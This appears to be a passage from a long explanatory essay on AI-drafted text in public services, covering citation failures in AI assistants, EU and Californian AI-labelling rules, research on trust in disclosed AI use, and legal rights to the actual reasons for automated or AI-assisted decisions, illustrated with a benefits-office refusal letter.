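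The paper concludes that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully, and that explanations need not cause overreliance when the evidence is at hand. The second conclusion fits the data, but the first goes beyond them because every group had the documents. People could also reject a verdict by choosing "do more research", which carried no penalty and did not require them to find the mistake. For a caseworker with a long queue, every such choice takes time. It would therefore be wrong to credit the documents with the whole difference between the 36% of wrong verdicts that people used here and the 77% of wrong answers that Kim and colleagues' participants accepted when they had both an explanation and links.

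The researchers had removed the publishers' names from the documents, and participants looked for other signs of quality. Several treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. This is a reason to be cautious about figures in letters, because "£17,200" may make a refusal look carefully checked even if nobody checked it.

### Three ways a citation can fail

All these experiments used real sources that were relevant to the question. Outside the laboratory, a citation can fail in three ways.

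- **The source does not exist.** The model may produce a web address or a document title that looks right but leads nowhere.
- **The source exists but does not support the claim.** It may be about something else, or lack the figure in question.
- **The source supports the claim, but the model did not rely on it.** The March statement does show £17,200, but in the engineer's test the finding came from the "previously refused" stamp. This is the problem of faithfulness again, with a link in place of a reason.

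The best-known figures on sourcing come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, and a significant problem with sourcing in 31%.

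The rate of sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate, since the other three average about 18%. It gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to verify, such as writing "according to" a broadcaster without linking to that broadcaster. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, and the EBU suspects that this encouraged Gemini to name broadcasters without using their material. Without that instruction, the same questions might have produced fewer such claims.

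The 31% combines several faults, including missing links, so it isn't a rate for any one of the three failures. The journalists found examples of the first two. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced links to pages that had never existed, some on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted articles on sensitive subjects. Perplexity cited a page for its claim that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page contains no such description. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called references of this kind "ceremonial citations".

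These figures don't include the third failure because the journalists had only the answers and the links, and couldn't tell from these what the model had relied on. The closest problem they found was source lists padded with pages the answer didn't refer to. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Flemish broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012.

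These rates describe products that are well over a year old. Among the answers the BBC evaluated, the share with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The EBU (2025) wrote in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No repeat seems to have appeared in 2026, and a July news report from Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gives the 2025 figures.

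An office can guard against the first failure easily. Its model cites pages in a file, and a simple program can confirm that page 14 exists and is a bank statement. The other two take more work:

| Failure | Example in the benefits office | How to discover it |
|---|---|---|
| No such source | A reference to page 52 of a forty-page file | Look for the page |
| Source does not support the claim | The March statement shows £12,700 | Read the page |
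| Model relied on something else | The stamp decided the finding | Change the file and run the model again |

How much the third failure matters depends on the reader's question. If the applicant only wants to know whether her account held £17,200 in March, she can check the statement, regardless of what the model relied on. But a reader may also take the citation as a sign that the model weighed the file and found this page decisive. If the model reached its conclusion some other way and then cited a page that supported it, the reader learns nothing from the citation about any pages that contradict that conclusion.

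### What the applicant would need

To check a statement against its source, a reader needs access to the source, enough time to read it, and enough knowledge to recognise a mistake. Some participants in these experiments had no access to the source. Irons and colleagues gave one group only a model's explanation, and half of the answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment came without links. Similarly, the applicant has her own bank statement but not the file, which stays in the office, so she can't discover that the summary left out page 31. Even on the open web, the EBU's journalists found citations to real articles behind a paywall, which many readers can't open.

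Time is less of a problem for her, with a single letter about her rent, than for the caseworker, who has hundreds of summaries to read. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. But she may lack time to obtain the papers. If the office takes three weeks to send a copy of the file and she has a month to ask for a review, she has about a week left to read forty pages and write her reply.

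She knows whose money is in the account, but she may not know how the office counts savings. Suppose the letter does everything that the research on sources seems to recommend, and reads: "Your savings are above £16,000. See your bank statement for March, which shows £17,200." She checks the statement and finds the £17,200, then confirms the £16,000 limit on the office's website. The mistake is the letter's unstated assumption that all the money counts as hers. To catch it, she would have to know that the office counts only her own money, and that leaving out her sister's £3,000 puts her below the limit. If she doesn't know that rule, checking the source may leave her more certain that the refusal was right, and less likely to ask for a review, than if the letter had cited nothing.

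## When must readers be told that AI wrote a text, and what does the label tell them?

The refusal letter could also carry an AI label, such as "We used AI to draft this letter". European Union law has required labels on certain published AI-written texts since 2 August 2026, but it doesn't require one on a letter like this. A publisher may leave the label off if a competent person has reviewed the text and somebody takes responsibility for it.

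### Published, informative and of public interest

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires deployers that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. Deployers are organisations or people who use an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide the disclosure requirement into three tests.

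A text is published if a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated people could read it, whether or not they have to pay. This excludes messages to a small closed group, texts for an organisation's own staff (such as pages on an internal network), and private correspondence, even when it is professional.

The publisher must also aim to inform the public, which means communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. Finally, the subject must be relevant to society at large and deserve public debate or scrutiny. Under the guidelines, such subjects can be local, and they include politics, public services, the courts, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate.

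The guidelines give examples on both sides. Unless a human has reviewed them, these need a label:

- an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision
- AI-altered parts of a lifestyle article on how various diets affect a disease
- AI-altered reports for investors on a listed company's website
- an AI-written storm warning on a weather institute's social media page

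A fantasy novel doesn't need a label, and neither does an advertisement, a chatbot's news summary visible only to the person who requested it, or a consultant's legal compliance advice to a client. The Commission doesn't give a reason for each example, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer. The novel isn't meant to inform, the summary and the advice aren't published, and the advertisement doesn't concern the public interest. The exclusion for advertisements doesn't cover claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability, so a description of a breakfast cereal could need a label if it includes a claim that the cereal lowers cholesterol.

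The benefits office in our example is British, and the Act binds deployers outside the EU only if they foresee that people in the EU will use the output. Suppose there is an office just like it in Dublin:

| AI-written text | Does Article 50(4) require a label? |
|---|---|
| Summary of the applicant's file | No, because only staff read it |
| Refusal letter | No, because it is correspondence with one person |
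| Web page on how the office counts savings | Yes, unless the review exception applies |
| Public notice that next week's payments will be late | Yes, unless the review exception applies |
| Chatbot's answer to one applicant | No, but under Article 50(1) people must normally learn that they are dealing with an AI system |

So the rule protects people who read the office's website but not the woman whose rent depends on the letter. This follows from the rule's purpose, which the European Commission describes as reducing risks such as deception, misinformation and manipulation at scale. A mistake in her letter doesn't mislead the public, however much it harms her. Any right she has to reasons for the refusal must come from other laws. Article 50(4) wouldn't help asylum claimants whose cases the Home Office summarises with AI either, because the summaries stay inside the ministry.

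### When human review removes the label

A publisher may leave the label off if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions must hold. (A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

The European Commission counts a text as reviewed only if someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines its substance, which includes at least checking its facts. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, exercises the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. It is not enough to correct spelling or grammar, sign off quickly, run a software check or merely have an editorial policy.

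If the label is a warning that a text may mislead, the publisher should have to look for misleading statements before removing it. Suppose the office's web page wrongly states that all the money in an account counts as the account holder's savings. The page would pass a spelling check and still mislead readers as much as before.

Some of the guidelines' examples show that the same kind of text may need a label in one case but not in another. A public safety warning needs no label if an official approves it first and the agency takes responsibility for it, but the weather institute's unreviewed storm warning needs one. Articles that one AI system writes and another edits still need a label if the human editor only glances at the grammar.

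Using AI again after the review can cancel the exception. Suppose an official at the Dublin office checks the page on savings, including the sentence "Money that belongs to someone else does not count." The next day a colleague has a model shorten the page, and the model cuts that sentence. The official has not reviewed the shortened page, so the office must either have it reviewed or label it. The guidelines apply this to any "substantive" AI intervention after sign-off. Fixing a comma presumably leaves the exception intact, but the guidelines give no example of where a small change becomes substantive.

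Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public should be able to find the name and contact details of whoever holds it easily. Those details are more useful than a label to a reader who wants to know who is responsible for a text, but they may be hard to find. The Commission suggests a website's terms and conditions as one place for them, yet it rejects terms of use as a place for AI labels because people often don't read such terms.

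The exception depends on how carefully someone checked the text, and even careful people miss mistakes. A reviewer who relies on the model's own reasons might miss most of them, as Irons and colleagues' participants did when they had no other information. The missing label doesn't tell a reader whether the reviewer had what they needed to find mistakes.

### A label for people and a mark for machines

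Article 50(2) places a separate duty on providers, the organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service. They must mark the systems' output in a form that software can read, and make a way of detecting the mark available. People easily confuse this mark with the visible label.

This duty applies whether or not the text is published, whatever its subject, and even if a human has reviewed it. A web page that an official has checked may therefore have no visible label but still contain a machine-readable mark. The refusal letter may contain one too. The main exceptions are for light editing, such as correcting grammar. Summarising or substantially rewriting a text still requires a mark. The European Commission also exempts some internal business systems, but only if their output is strictly technical, stays inside the organisation and reaches a limited number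 of staff. A summary of somebody's savings probably isn't technical enough to qualify.

The two duties differ for translations. An AI translation needs no machine-readable mark. But the guidelines list a translated article that a human has reviewed among the texts exempt from the visible label, which implies that an unreviewed translation could need the label.

Marking text is harder than marking pictures. An image file can carry metadata (information attached to the file), but plain text can't. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) therefore accepts a watermark alone for plain text. A text watermark usually works by biasing the model's choice of tokens towards a pattern that a detector can recognise, and a short text offers few such choices. The code exempts very short texts but requires watermarks in plain text of more than 200 tokens,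 or roughly 150 English words, though it acknowledges that they may be less reliable there than in very long texts.

Because a poor detector can mislead people, the code lets providers restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until better detectors exist. An applicant in Dublin who suspected that a model had written her letter might therefore have a watermarked text and no way to check it. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, so there has been little time to see how well these measures work.

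### The code of practice, and how firm the rules are

The code also describes the visible label. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (10 June 2026). The label's icon consists of the letters "AI", and two of its three versions add the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests, icons with such a word were significantly clearer and easier to notice. The icon should appear prominently at the start of a text, for example near the headline, and a publisher may label only the part that AI wrote.

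By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections, according to the European Commission (2026). The providers' section had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The deployers' section had 219, among them the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and Barcelona's provincial council. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can show that they comply with the law by following it. Organisations that haven't signed have to show that their own methods are good enough.

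A signatory that uses the review exception needs a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes how review works, though media companies can rely on their existing procedures. Signatories don't have to record each review. This spares small publishers a lot of paperwork, but an inspector who asks whether anyone checked a particular page may find only a general description of the review process.

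Article 50 is binding, but the guidelines are not. Breaching the article can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could decide that "human review" requires more or less than the Commission thinks. When the European Commission (2026) approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July, it said they would apply only after formal adoption in all language versions. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now lists them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

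### Private messages to patients in California

California requires labels on a kind of private message that the EU rule leaves out. Under the California Legislature's *AB 3030* (2024), a hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and clear instructions for reaching a human. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, as *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) reported in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*. According to Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024), the duty applies to every such message, even if the patient has had one before. It doesn't apply to messages about appointments or bills.

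The law was still in force in August 2026, when the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) both treated it as current. The two boards were examining AB 1979, a bill to protect clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs their care. The version they examined would add a separate section to the health code and leave the disclaimer rule unchanged.

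The instructions for reaching a human are the best part of California's rule. A patient who doubts a message about her test results can call the number provided, whereas the AI label only adds to her doubt.

But the rule has an exemption much like the EU's. Under Section 1339.75 of the California Health and Safety Code, neither the disclaimer nor the instructions are necessary if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. California sets no minimum for this review comparable to the Commission's fact-checking. A nurse who checks a draft against the laboratory report meets the requirement, but a doctor who skims forty drafts between appointments might also claim to. Metnick, a partner at the law firm Sheppard Mullin, notes the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises providers to make sure that review doesn't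 become a formality.

California's disclaimer also concerns only who wrote the message. The Medical Board of California points out that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients that they use AI in their practice. If a model suggests a diagnosis and the doctor types the message herself, AB 3030 requires no disclaimer, even though AI influenced the diagnosis, which matters most to the patient. Likewise, if the caseworker at the benefits office had written the refusal without help, a label on AI-drafted letters would have revealed nothing about the summary that led him to refuse.

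### Origin without accuracy

An AI label shows only that AI wrote the text, without giving an accuracy figure or a reason. The notice on the refusal letter would be just as true if the letter had counted the sister's £3,000 correctly.

If publishers labelled text only where Article 50(4) requires it, the label would be more useful, because it would mark text that nobody has properly checked. But the icon reads "AI generated", so readers would have to know about the exception to infer this. A cautious publisher may also label text it has reviewed, and the same icon then appears on both checked and unchecked text.

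A missing label is even harder to interpret. Suppose that of 1,000 public web pages, people wrote 600 without AI, models wrote 350 that somebody reviewed, and models wrote 50 that nobody reviewed. If every publisher labels exactly what the law requires, the 50 unreviewed pages have labels and the other 950 don't. A reader who assumes that the unlabelled pages were written without AI will be wrong about 350 of them, or 37%. An EU reader can infer even less from a missing label on a letter, since Article 50(4) doesn't cover letters.

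### What readers make of the label

The best-known experiments on disclosing AI use found that disclosure consistently reduced trust, whether it was voluntary or mandatory. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Schilke and Reimann, reports 13 of these experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in all, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The people who disclosed using AI included supervisors, professors, analysts and artists, and some experiments tested organisations such as investment funds. Trust fell less, but still fell, among participants who had favourable attitudes to technology or thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to people seeing work done with AI as less legitimate.

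These experiments measured trust in whoever used the AI, not belief in a particular statement. A label on the refusal letter might make the applicant think less of the office without making her doubt the £17,200 figure. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Rae that separated the two. Readers trusted the quality of the writing about equally with and without an AI label, but thought the writers of labelled text were less qualified and had made less effort.

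In other studies the label did affect how people judged the text. Akpinar and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which identical texts got far better ratings when labeled "Human" than when labeled "AI", a difference that accuracy can't explain. Researchers writing in UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cite a similar result for news from their own 2022 paper, "News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less".

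Medical answers are the closest match to the messages that AB 3030 covers. Glessmer (2025) quotes a study by Shekar and colleagues in which participants rated AI-generated answers as highly as doctors' answers or higher, especially when the AI answers were accurate. Yet participants trusted answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor. The label "doctor assisted by AI" brought no significant improvement.

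This finding complicates the Californian exemption. A clinic that has a doctor review its AI drafts can send them under the doctor's name alone and gain the extra trust the name brings. Patients are right to trust the message more if the doctor really checked it, but they can't tell whether she did. If the clinic volunteers that AI helped, it may lose that extra trust. However, the participants were rating answers in a study, and a patient who knows her doctor may react differently.

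Akpinar and colleagues' own experiment tested what happens when readers have to guess who wrote a text. They showed 69 people with machine-learning expertise abstracts of research papers. Each abstract had three versions: the authors' original, one that a model wrote from the full paper, and one in which the model edited the original. The originals dated from before ChatGPT's release, so they were unlikely to have been written with AI. The researchers told some participants who had written each version and left the rest to judge for themselves.

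The guessers couldn't reliably tell the versions apart, although they were confident in their answers. Across the study, readers rated the edited abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully AI-written ones worst. They also rated an abstract higher when they believed a human had written it, whether or not they were right. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now old, so a current model's abstracts might not come last. The effect of readers' beliefs is less likely to depend on the model.

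### Is the lost trust worth it?

The strongest objection to labels is that they may make readers equally suspicious of accurate and inaccurate text. Suppose a label makes readers 10 percentage points less likely to believe a page, whether or not it is accurate, and that 90 of every 100 labelled pages are accurate. Someone who reads all 100 would then believe, on average, one fewer inaccurate page and nine fewer accurate ones.

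As with a model's choice between guessing and declining, whether that is a good trade depends on what a mistake costs. Let f be the share of labelled texts that are wrong, H the harm of believing a wrong one, and B the benefit of believing a right one. A label that lowers belief equally in both does more good than harm only if

f × H > (1 − f) × B, or H / B > (1 − f) / f

If 10% of the texts are wrong, a label that lowers belief in right and wrong texts equally helps readers only if believing a wrong text does more than nine times as much harm as believing a right one does good. That is plausible for a drug dose but much less so for a library's opening hours. The ratio must exceed about 2.3 if 30% are wrong, and 49 if careful review has reduced the share to 2%. By this reasoning, the lawmakers were right to exempt reviewed text, provided that the review removes most of the mistakes.

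There is fairly good evidence that labels reduce belief in accurate text. In a study by Walker and colleagues, also summarised by Akpinar and colleagues, students preferred correct AI answers to experts' answers when they didn't know the source, but preferred the experts' answers once they saw labels. Because the AI answers were correct, the labels steered students away from good answers without protecting them from errors.

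Still, leaving labels off doesn't remove the suspicion. Readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study penalised abstracts they believed were AI-written, and they guessed badly, so some of the penalty must have fallen on human authors. The paper opens with a worse case, in which the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student after reviewers judged that his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's. He maintained that he had used AI only to check his grammar. Reliable labels would at least direct readers' suspicion at texts that AI did write.

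An organisation also takes a risk if it doesn't disclose its use of AI. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it, and an office that sends thousands of AI-drafted letters can hardly count on keeping this secret. In an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers add that they don't know whether disclosure will continue to reduce trust, since people may grow less suspicious as AI becomes more common and more reliable.

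Readers may also want a label for reasons other than accuracy. A reader may want to know whether anyone thought about her case before writing to her, and she can't tell that from a letter's accuracy. If the applicant knew that a model had summarised her forty pages, she could also ask what the summary contained. She would probably not think to ask if she assumed the caseworker had read the file. For her to know about the summary, the label would have to mention it as well as the letter.

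The expected loss of trust also gives publishers a reason to avoid the label. Under both the EU and the Californian rule, they can do so by having somebody review the text. If the review is thorough, readers lose the notice but get better text. A hasty review is cheaper and also removes the label, unless a regulator checks. The European Commission's guidelines rule out hasty reviews, but readers can't tell from an unlabelled page how thorough the review was.

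## When is a person owed the reasons for a decision, and can a generated rationale supply them?

A benefits office's web page explains its rule on savings, and a refusal letter applies that rule to a woman who then gets no help with her rent. A model may have written both, but only the letter announces a decision about the person reading it. Whether the law requires reasons depends mostly on that difference, and the law treats refusals of credit similarly.

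A lender can go from giving a customer information to making a credit decision within one conversation. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on notices to credit applicants, gives a mortgage example. If a lender looks at a customer's details, describes the loans she could qualify for and explains how to apply, it may treat the exchange as an inquiry. But if it tells her, based on those details, that it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of her bankruptcy, it has refused an application and owes her a notice. A lender's chatbot could presumably trigger the same duty with a single sentence.

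### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the strongest right to reasons when no human takes part in a decision. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

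*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a February 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, made those words much clearer. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract at €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information was untrue, since the actual profiling had marked her as unable to afford the €10.

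That court's expert wanted CK to receive her data, the formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step would do, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For the woman with £17,200, such an explanation might read: "We would have paid you if your savings had been below £16,000." She would then know which fact to dispute, even if she never learned how the software worked.

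The word "actually" matters most for generated rationales. The judges held that if the profiling differed from the account CK had received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the profiling it really carried out. A sensible explanation of a calculation the company did not use therefore does not meet the duty.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may therefore be able to check an explanation against material that the applicant never sees. Austria also could not keep a rule that generally put trade secrets first.

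Many organisations have a person make the decision using the software's output, which may take it outside Article 22. But in an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the judges held that a probability score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A credit bureau therefore can't escape the duty just because a bank makes the final decision. The caseworker in the benefits office may draw just as strongly on the line "Savings above the limit", but it is unclear whether the SCHUFA reasoning applies to a written summary that stays within one office.

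The applicant may have a simpler route, because the GDPR separately entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The CJEU indicated that CK could use this right to obtain the credit profile itself. By the same logic, an applicant in the EU could ask for the model's summary of her file, whoever made the decision.

### Does Article 86 of the AI Act apply yet?

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is closer to the applicant's situation, because it covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. An affected person can obtain an explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. It applies if:

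- the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's Annex III (with one category excepted)
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights

Annex III covers systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Whether a tool that only summarises files would count depends on the Act's classification rules.

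The starting date is less clear. On paper, the right has existed since 2 August 2026, the date originally set for Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but it did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

Article 86 may not bind anyone in practice yet. The postponed sections include the rules on which systems are high-risk. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III's starting date, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Every system now in use was on the market before December 2027, so a literal reading exempts all of today's deployers.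 But lawmakers who wanted to postpone Article 86 would arguably have listed it with the other postponed provisions. The amendment doesn't resolve this conflict, so an applicant in Dublin could cite Article 86 but would be unwise to rely on it.

She also might not know there was anything to ask about, because deployers' duty to inform people under Article 26(11) has been postponed too. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists a grace period for it. The delay doesn't weaken her GDPR rights, which Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves intact, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

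### Refusals of credit in the United States

American law has a narrower, more traditional duty that applies whether a person or a program refuses credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, the lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

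America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that a lender can't explain an adverse decision just by referring to its internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It also can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form. In an example from CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, a lender that counts references from banks but not from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A lender that had enough information to decide can't blame an incomplete application. Disclosing that it used a credit report isn't enough either, and an AI label would be insufficient for the same reason.

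The duty sets a lower standard for clarity. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how her car relates to repaying a loan. Describing what would have changed the result, as in the European approach, would help her more.

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with notices when lenders use complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*) but described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. The withdrawal matters less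 than it may seem because Regulation B and its commentary still require the actual reasons, and neither makes an exception for complicated software.

A more recent change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. It covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, so the rules on refusal notices stay as they were (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking factor, perhaps length of residence, disadvantages a protected group. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow claims on that ground, which may reduce what an applicant can do with a reason once she has it.

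The EU rules and Regulation B both require reasons that reflect how the decision was actually made, though neither governs a British benefits office. Whether a generated rationale meets that standard depends on who or what made the decision.

### When the model decides and explains itself

Suppose the office lets the model decide claims alone. The model reads the forty pages, writes "refuse" and adds "because savings are £17,200". The office can't simply copy that reason into the letter, because models' stated reasons often leave out whatever changed the answer. If the "previously refused" stamp on page 1 determined the outcome, the letter would give a false reason.

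To show that the reason is true, the office would need the exact file and prompt, the model version and its settings, and the results of rerunning the model on altered files. Twenty runs of each version might give either of these results:

| File given to the model | Refusals if savings decided it | Refusals if the stamp decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 20 |
| Savings changed to £12,000 | 0 | 19 |
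| Stamp removed | 20 | 1 |

The reruns would also give the office the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested, without relying on the model's own account. But they only test the changes that somebody thought to make, so an influence that nobody suspected would stay hidden. A saved reasoning trace can suggest what to change, but it is more text from the same model and can't replace the reruns. An office that rents its model may also be unable to do reruns once the supplier retires that version.

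Even a reason that passes this test may be incomplete. The family with both excess assets and a home it could live in was given only one of these grounds, though that ground was true. Under the American credit rules, a lender that uses a scoring system to refuse someone may not omit any principal reason. An office that adopted this standard would have to test for other grounds after confirming the first.

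So when the model decides, its rationale is at best a draft, and the office shouldn't send it until the reruns support it.

### When a scoring system decides and the model writes it up

A generated rationale is much more likely to supply the reasons for a decision if a separate system makes the decision and records how. Suppose a lender's scoring system gives points for four factors and requires 195 to pass, and an applicant gets 145. To find the principal reasons she failed, the lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The CFPB commentary accepts either method, along with any other that gives substantially similar results.

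| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 65 | 5 | 75 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 45 | **25** | 50 | **30** |
| Bank references | 30 | 40 | 10 | 70 | **40** |
| Age of automobile | 35 | 50 | **15** | 55 | 20 |

If the lender gives two reasons, comparing the applicant with those who barely passed yields length of residence and age of automobile, while comparing the applicant with everyone yields bank references and length of residence. The choice of principal reasons is therefore partly a convention, even when every number is on record. The lender should fix the method in advance. Otherwise, it could choose whichever reasons look better in each case.

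The factor scores, the averages, the method and the version of the scoring system make up the record that proves the letter true. The model only has to put the selected factors into plain language. It can still add a reason, drop one or change "bank references" to "credit history", but someone can catch these errors by comparing the letter with the record. Fixed sentences for each factor would be safer, though a model may explain the factors better to a particular reader.

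The record must also include the score that actually led to the refusal. In CK's case, the Austrian court suspected that the score Dun & Bradstreet sent her was not the one behind the phone company's decision. If so, a language model given that score would have written a more readable explanation with the same error.

In the benefits office, the scoring system could be a short program that compares a recorded balance with £16,000. The letter could then truthfully give the recorded balance of £17,200 as the reason. The refusal would still be wrong, because the program counted the sister's £3,000, but the applicant would know which figure to dispute.

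### When a caseworker decides and the model drafts the letter

The woman in the original example is in this position, and what matters most is whether the caseworker recorded his reasons before the model wrote the letter. If he first notes "refused: £17,200 in March statement, page 14, no other owner recorded" and the model turns the note into a letter, the letter can accurately report his reasons. If he instead gives the model the file and asks for a refusal, the reasons come from the model. His signature then shows that he accepted them, but not that they led him to refuse.

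American lenders face a strict version of this test. When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". The best evidence of what the caseworker reviewed would be a dated note he wrote before the model produced a draft, along with the summary he saw and a log of the pages he opened. Opening a page doesn't prove that he read it, but if he never opened page 31, a letter saying he considered everything she sent would be false.

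The caseworker may have read only the summary. The CFPB commentary has a useful rule for lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement. If the score neither passes nor fails an application, and a person then refuses it after considering both the score and the applicant's record, the reasons given must come from both stages. Under the same rule, the benefits office's letter would have to mention the summary. An honest letter might read: "An AI summary of your file gave your savings as £17,200. We relied on it and did not check who owned the money." Few offices would want to send that letter, so the caseworker has a good reason to read the file before deciding.

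### Officials rationalise too

Defenders of generated reasons can fairly reply that human officials also make up reasons afterwards. A caseworker may refuse a claim out of habit or irritation and then look for a reason that would survive an appeal. Similarly, in the experiments that secretly switched people's choices, people defended choices they had not made. If a decision letter had to describe accurately how the official reached the decision, few letters would qualify.

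On this view, reasons exist so that people can appeal decisions and hold the office accountable. They commit the office to a ground that the applicant can dispute and a tribunal can check against the file and the law. If the letter relies on her savings and she proves that £3,000 belongs to her sister, that ground fails, however the caseworker or the model actually reached the decision. The CJEU gave this view some support when it described the main purpose of the GDPR right as enabling people to express their point of view and contest the decision.

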